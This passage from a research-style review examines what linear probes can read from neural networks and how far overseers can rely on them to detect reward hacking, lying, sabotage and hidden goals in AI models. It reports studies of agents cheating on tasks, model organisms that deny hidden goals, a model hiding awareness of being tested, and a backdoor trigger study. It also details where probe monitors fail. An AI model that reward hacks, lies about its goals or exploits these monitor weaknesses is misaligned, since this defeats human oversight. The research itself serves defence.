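where $\varnothing$ means that the decoder sees no activation. It is the reduction in the best achievable loss, in bits, from seeing the activations. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible decoder, this is ordinary mutual information. For linear regression with squared error, it is proportional to $R^2$.

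In the earlier XOR example with two random bits, a decoder with no input has a loss of 1 bit. A linear probe on the two bits can do no better, so the linearly usable information is 0. A nonlinear decoder can reduce the loss to 0, so the usable information for that decoder is 1 bit. Once a hidden unit adds the AND of the two bits to the representation, the linearly usable information also rises to 1 bit. Computation can thus create usable information, just as decrypting a message makes it more informative to a reader without the key.

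The accuracy gap between a nonlinear and a linear probe estimates how much information about a concept the network encodes nonlinearly, but the nonlinear probe may be computing the concept itself. Training the same nonlinear probe on the raw input can test this. If it does just as well there, the network may have contributed nothing to the probe's accuracy.

A gap of zero between the linear and nonlinear probes is also ambiguous, because both may have succeeded or both may have failed. Both failed on the smallest recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues, although those networks' states held nearly the whole sequence. With few labels, the gap can be negative. In 72 settings with language models, Hai and Li's nonlinear probe with one hidden layer had a median AUROC 0.015 below that of the linear probe. In theory, a set of decoders that includes all the linear ones can extract at least as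 much as those alone, so a negative gap is a sign of too little training data.

### A test that could implicate the architecture

Suppose a linear probe can read "this sentence contradicts an earlier one" from architecture A but not B. To test whether architecture is the reason, a researcher could train several copies of each on the same text with the same objective, and compare them at the same prediction loss. The networks should also answer questions about contradictions equally well, because otherwise B may not have learned the concept. The probes should go on the middle layers because, by Lee and Kondor's theorem, a difference in the final layer would mostly reflect different outputs.

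The probes also need equal capacity and equal chances of a lucky score. A probe that reads 4,096 activations has four times as many weights as one that reads 1,024, so it can memorise more. Trying 48 layers of one network and 12 of another gives the first more chances of a lucky score, unless the researcher picks the layer using separate data. Each architecture needs its own probe because their activation spaces differ. To avoid the problem that Jayabahu found with retrained probes, the researcher should train several probes on each network, using different samples that all separate the concept from its likely confounders.

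A learning curve, which plots the score against the number of labels, can then distinguish between explanations. The AUROCs below are invented. In each row, linear probes on A reach 0.90 with 100 labels and 0.99 with 10,000.

| Likely explanation | B, linear, 100 labels | B, linear, 10,000 labels | B, nonlinear, 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak in B | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Entangled in B | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
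| Absent from this layer of B, or hidden from both probes | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

If the concept is weak in B, a monitor for B can work but needs more labelled examples, which may be hard to get for rare misbehaviour. If it is entangled, the linear probe's performance levels off and more labels won't help. If both probes fail although B answers questions about contradictions correctly, the information must be available somewhere else, such as in another layer or at an earlier token. If probes fail on A as well, the comparison is not evidence about architecture, and the labels are the first thing to check.

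A researcher can't attribute any of these patterns to the architecture until it holds across random seeds. If architecture made no difference, the chance that all five networks of one architecture would score above all five of the other is 2 in 252, or 0.8%. With three networks of each, it is 2 in 20, or 10%. Adding labels or probes doesn't make up for having too few networks. Scores might also split within architecture B, with some networks near 0.60 and others near 0.97. The transformers that Saurez and colleagues trained on modular division varied in this way. The architecture would then allow both kinds of representation, and the researcher would need many more seeds to estimate how often each occurs.

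The researcher should also repeat the test with another optimiser and another dataset, since the ranking of the transformer and Mamba-2 in Fu and colleagues' experiment depended on the optimiser.

Even a consistent difference between A and B would not show which part of the design causes it. A researcher could find out by changing one component at a time, as Fu and colleagues did when they added residual connections to an LSTM. It also helps to know where in the network the concept stops being readable. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* that a linear map that loses no information, with or without an added offset, does not change whether two classes are linearly separable. So if two classes are linearly separable before a layer but not after it, the cause must be a nonlinear step or one that discards information. A lossless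 linear map can still reduce a concept's share of the variance, making the concept harder to read with few labeled examples.

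## How far can oversight rely on linear probes?

Linear probes can help overseers screen large numbers of AI transcripts for cheating, lying and sabotage, but they can't yet establish that a particular model isn't lying. They often fail on kinds of deception that their training data didn't cover. Their tendency to rely on strongly represented features may make this worse, though nobody has measured how much it affects a safety probe. No study of safety probes has isolated the effect of architecture either.

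### Why overseers use probes

A probe takes little extra computation to run, because the network already computes the activations. For an activation of 4,000 numbers, a linear probe adds about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate monitoring model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations to process the same token, or two million times as many. This difference matters when overseers have many transcripts to check. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), Anthropic's recent investigation of cybersecurity incidents involved 481 million transcripts.

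Probes also don't depend on what a model writes. Overseers can read the reasoning that many models write out before answering, but this reasoning may become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

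### Cheating on tasks

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task without doing what its designers wanted. Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested the open models Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three benchmarks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs. Its definition is broad and includes copying a memorised solution when the instructions say to solve the problem.

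Goodfire looked for a direction in the activations that accompanies reward hacking by taking the difference between the average activations of two groups of simple synthetic code examples. Probes for reward hacking caught cases that a language model missed when reading the agents' reasoning, and they generalised well beyond their training data.

To check what the direction represents, Goodfire searched internet text for the passages that activated it most. One was about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests. Another was about a program that hid information in an image to cheat at its task. So the direction responds to more than code. But both passages describe cheating by someone else, so they would also activate a direction for the topic of cheating. A probe for the topic might flag an agent that merely reads about a loophole.

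### Lying on request and lying after training

In a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They asked each model trivia questions it had answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and added instructions that led it to answer honestly or to lie. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

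They also built 13 model organisms, which are models trained to have a known fault so that researchers can test detectors on them. One treats every user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately does badly on maths questions asked in English. All 13 are versions of two models with 27 billion parameters.

Two of the detectors are probes on activations from a single layer. The Apollo probe, based on earlier work by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, is trained on true and false facts paired with honest or deceptive instructions. The Did-You-Lie probe uses the activation when the model answers the question "did you lie?". The third detector in the table uses the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The figures are median balanced accuracies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on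 honest answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, model organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, model organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes ranked the model organisms' answers about equally well, but the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was close to chance, probably because its threshold was in the wrong place. Cooney and colleagues had set the thresholds to give a 1% alarm rate on ordinary chat, and the score that gives that rate may be very different in an interrogation about hidden behaviour.

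The probes also failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues put the gender instructions in a prompt instead of training them into the model, the Apollo probe still did badly, so it couldn't reliably detect this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop in accuracy on the trained model.

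The fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, did best on the model organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only answers where the reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also checked whether the belief affected other tasks, such as translating a sentence into French, where word endings can depend on the speaker's gender. The two groups of gender organisms used the intended gender in 60% and 78% of cases, so some of the denials that count as lies may be sincere.

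### Sabotage and hidden goals

The research organisation FAR.AI got much better results from larger probes and more training data. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In most of them, the assistant gives a true or false answer, the user asks something like "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant says that it did or didn't.

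They trained four kinds of probe on this collection. The linear probe uses one logistic regression per layer and averages their scores. The second replaces each regression with a small nonlinear network. The other two combine activations from many tokens and layers, and one of them, the axial probe, is a small transformer.

In the main test, AI agents carried out ordinary computer tasks, and some were also instructed to pursue a hidden side task. After each action, Hollinsworth and colleagues inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest language models that read only the agents' actions.

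For most of the larger models, all four kinds of probe were within 0.05 of each other. Kimi K3 was the exception:

| Probe on Kimi K3 | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0.89 |
| Nonlinear, same activations | 0.94 |
| Many tokens and layers | 0.98 |

A linear probe missed a signal in Kimi K3 that larger probes detected. Some of that signal may be entangled, and some may be spread over several tokens and layers. The larger probes may also have computed part of the answer themselves.

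Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested for hidden goals in eight model organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. They compared denials of a goal the model had with denials of goals it didn't. A monitor that reads only the answers can't distinguish the two, because the same denial can be true for one model and false for another. The axial probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender organisms, and 0.63 for the one that does badly at maths.

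Because the networks were the same, the improvement over the earlier AUROC of 0.75 must come from the probes, their training data or the way the researchers asked and selected the questions, rather than from architecture.

A method with no training did as well as the axial probe, with a median AUROC over the eight organisms of 0.913 against 0.908. It compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two possible answers to "Did you respond truthfully?". As with "king" and "queen" earlier, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is a weighted sum of the final activation, so this method is a linear probe whose weights are already in the model. Once a suitable question had brought the information into the final activation, which was the hard part, a weighted sum was enough to detect the false denials in most of these organisms.

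One model organism steers enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company but behaves normally with free users. The probe detected its denials of this goal to enterprise customers with an AUROC of 0.997, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when it talks to free users. A probe's success in one setting is therefore weak evidence that it will work in another, even on the same weights.

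### A good ranking can still miss most cases

An overseer has to choose a threshold for flagging a probe's scores, and an AUROC close to 1 doesn't guarantee that a good one exists. *AgentDecept* (2026) tests a linear probe that detects falsification by AI agents, with an AUROC of 0.979. When the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification. When it was set to flag 1%, the probe caught only 18.9%.

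Even a 2% false alarm rate per turn may be too high. If a run has 20 neutral turns and the false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or 33%, so about a third of harmless runs would need a second check. A probe can still save a lot of work by filtering transcripts for a monitor that takes more compute, but a strict threshold misses most of the real cases.

Small mistakes in setting a probe's threshold can also change its reported detection rate. In 2025, *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* reported that Apollo Research's probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1% on unrelated chat. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and got 73.2% after correcting it.

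### How an easy correlate could mislead a probe

The earlier experiments on variance shares suggest one way a safety probe could fail. Suppose an overseer wants to detect lies, but every lie in the training data follows an instruction to deceive. The instruction may be simpler to represent than the lie and account for more of the variance in the activations. A probe trained on these data would then rely mostly on the instruction. It would miss lies that nobody asked for and raise false alarms when a model ignores the instruction and answers honestly.

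A small calculation shows how much the training data can help. Let the target $t$ and the correlate $e$ each be $+1$ or $-1$, equally often. They have perpendicular directions with variances $\lambda_t$ and $\lambda_e$, and there is noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The labels follow the target, and the correlate disagrees with it in a fraction $d$ of the training examples. With unlimited examples, a least-squares probe gives a new input a score proportional to $A e + B t$, plus noise, where

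$$A = c\,\lambda_e \sigma^2, \qquad B = \lambda_t\left[\lambda_e(1 - c^2) + \sigma^2\right], \qquad c = 1 - 2d.$$

If $A$ is larger than $B$, the probe tends to follow the correlate when the correlate and the target disagree. The table gives the correlate's share of the score, $A/(A+B)$, for a target with $\lambda_t = 0.05$ and noise with $\sigma^2 = 0.02$.

| Training examples where they disagree | Strong correlate ($\lambda_e = 0.5$) | Weak correlate ($\lambda_e = 0.05$) |
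|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 50% |
| 1% | 83% | 47% |
| 5% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 44% | 30% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% |

Without counterexamples, even the weak correlate makes up half the score, so poor training data are enough to make a probe unreliable. A strong correlate makes the problem worse and harder to fix. It makes up more than half the score until about 8% of the examples contradict it, whereas any counterexamples reduce the weak correlate's share to less than half. Without the noise, the probe would ignore both correlates as soon as the data contained a few counterexamples.

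### Does the evidence fit?

Several studies found the errors that this argument predicts. Apollo Research's probe gave much lower scores to ordinary chat than to its deception scenarios, which its developers took as a sign that it may partly detect deception-related content. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe spurious correlations and false alarms on honest responses. The choice of instructions for generating the honest and deceptive training examples accounted for 70.6% of the variance in their probes' performance. But they conclude that these instructions capture deceptive intent rather than particular content, which counts against the idea that such probes only detect a topic.

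Probes also transfer badly between datasets. *Cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes* covers five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from the training dataset, but 0.468 on other datasets. An average this close to 0.5 could mean that the probes had no signal, or that some ranked the answers correctly and others in reverse. Kumar reports a similar drop in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

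*AgentDecept* is the clearest example of a probe detecting deception without reading what the deceiver believes. Gemini produced the runs, but the probe used activations from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. The AUROC of 0.979 therefore reflects only what a second model could pick up from the text. Such a probe can catch falsification that leaves traces in a transcript, but not a lie that looks exactly like an honest answer.

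Narrow training data could also explain all of these results, whatever the variance shares. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained whole language models to detect lies. On unfamiliar cases, these detectors barely beat language models that had only been given instructions. Poor generalisation is therefore not specific to linear probes. It could still involve a preference for easy features, since Lampinen and colleagues found the same preference in nonlinear classifiers.

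The results on model organisms could also arise because some of the models lack the belief that the probe is meant to detect. If a model has learned to deny something as a reflex, it has no contradicting belief for a probe to find. The organism that does badly at maths may be such a case. The probe's AUROC on it rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when Hollinsworth and colleagues put an example of the hidden behaviour in the context, so without the example the model may not have connected the question with its own behaviour.

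A researcher could test the role of variance shares by choosing two correlates that predict the training labels equally well, measuring how much of the variance each explains, and seeing which one the probe follows on new data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) takes a step toward this test with Llama-3.1-8B. It trains probes on role-playing data using different subsets of the 100 principal components with the most variance, and tests them on insider trading and deliberate underperformance. A study limited to these components could miss a concept with a very small share of the variance.

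### Does any of this isolate architecture?

None of these detector studies isolates the effect of architecture. The 31 models in the AI Security Institute's study differ in size, training data and training method as well as architecture, and so do the three model families in FAR.AI's. Kimi K3's architecture or its training might explain why the linear probe did worse on it. Hollinsworth and colleagues ruled out one simpler explanation, that Kimi K3 keeps its earlier reasoning in the context. When they kept this reasoning for another family, Nemotron-3, the larger probes gained no advantage over the simpler ones.

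A probe can also become less accurate when the architecture stays the same. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two language models, updated the models, and retested the unchanged probes. Compressing the models by storing their weights less precisely did little harm. Fine-tuning with LoRA, a common method that trains small added weight matrices, lowered the probes' AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases, and in 54% when the model had been compressed first. So a difference of this size between two models with different architectures could easily come from how developers fine-tuned them.

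The probes' fragility also depended on the concept. Across all updates, the AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, but in only 8% for probes that detect whether a model will refuse.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is Cammarata's study of neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In the last layer of an image network from the Inception family, almost none of the neurons were easy for people to interpret. After several improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100% of them were. This large effect of design on representation doesn't necessarily change what a linear probe can read, because the probe can combine neurons.

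### Models that reason without words

A continuous-thought model reasons by feeding its last activation back in as the next input, without first turning it into a word. An overseer then has no written reasoning to read and depends more on probes. One of the best reasons to expect a linear probe to work is that a linear output layer reads the last activation. But that reason doesn't apply during continuous thought, because the activation goes back through the whole network, which can decode it nonlinearly.

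Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, trained GPT-2 to reason in this way about 10,000 social situations. In the training examples, the trigger token T came with immoral reasoning, and the trigger token O allowed that reasoning to affect the answer.

| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Moral answers in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | 94.2% |
| T | Immoral | 91.7% |
| O | Moral | 93.8% |
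| T and O | Immoral | 12.4% |

Ramjee trained linear probes to tell "T and O" from "O", where the model's answers differ. Ramjee then tested them on telling "T" from no trigger, where the answers are almost the same. Accuracy on this test fell steadily from 89.4% at the first of six thought steps to 58.3% at the last. Ramjee concludes that the model plans something harmful early and then suppresses it, and that monitors should therefore concentrate on the first steps.

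A probe could produce the same pattern by detecting a trace of the token T, since only one of the two prompts in each comparison contains it. That trace would probably be strongest right after the prompt and fade with each step. O could serve as a control in the same data, because it has no effect on the reasoning or the answer when T is absent. If a probe detects O just as well at the first step, and its accuracy fades in the same way, the result for T is weak evidence of harmful planning.

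The experiment also can't show how continuous thought changes what a probe can read, because it has no matching model that writes its reasoning in words. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, is also far smaller than current models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists transfer to architectures other than transformers among the open problems of interpretability research.

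### What overseers can do

Better training data is the most promising remedy because it helps both when a probe fails from narrow coverage and when it fails by relying on an easy correlate. In FAR.AI's experiments, results on sabotage were still improving at the full training set size. But the smaller sets drew equally on all 28 sources, so the comparison measured the benefit of more data, not of more variety. Cooney and colleagues tried more varied training data for the Apollo probe, and its median balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. Variety probably helps only if it includes cases that separate the target from its correlates. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) also emphasizes coverage.

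Overseers can also match the probe to the shape of the representation, for example by combining layers and tokens or by fitting curves, as the Manifold Probe does. The results on Kimi K3 show that this can help a lot. Cooney and colleagues expect probes that read several layers to do better than their best single-layer detector on GLM 5.1, which had a balanced accuracy of only 0.91 even with extensive tuning. But a more flexible probe can also learn more shortcuts, so it needs the same counterexamples.

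Probes need retesting on every new model and after fine-tuning, which often degraded them in Duan's experiments. Retraining the probes recovered most of the lost performance, so the concepts were usually still readable, but in a slightly different direction. Realigning the updated model's activations, which needs no labels, repaired all 111 degraded probes selected for that test. Realignment requires the old and new models to have matching layers, so a change of architecture would normally require a new probe. Retesting also requires enough positive examples to detect a failure, and these are hard to get for rare behaviour.

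Finally, overseers can combine probes with other evidence. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope" that lie detectors are one useful tool among several from a "strong hope" that they can support confident claims about what a model believes. An example of such a claim is that there is at least a 95% probability that the model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong hope out of reach for current methods. FAR.AI's later results strengthen the case for the weak hope, but the probe didn't fire with free users, which shows how much the strong hope would require.

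Some of this other evidence needs no labels, so it avoids the problem of features that merely correlate with the labels. Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but worse than trained classifiers. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models, where nobody knows in advance which labels to collect.

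Anthropic's method for translating activations into text trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that when Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the descriptions referred to avoiding detection.

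Unlike a probe, a text description of a model's activations can reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for. But the method that produces these descriptions, like a sparse autoencoder, is trained to reconstruct activations accurately, so it may favour features that account for much of the variance. It could therefore miss a rare or weakly represented concept that a dedicated probe would detect. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly, because models' written reasoning may become less informative. Both probes and text descriptions become less trustworthy if developers train a model to satisfy them.
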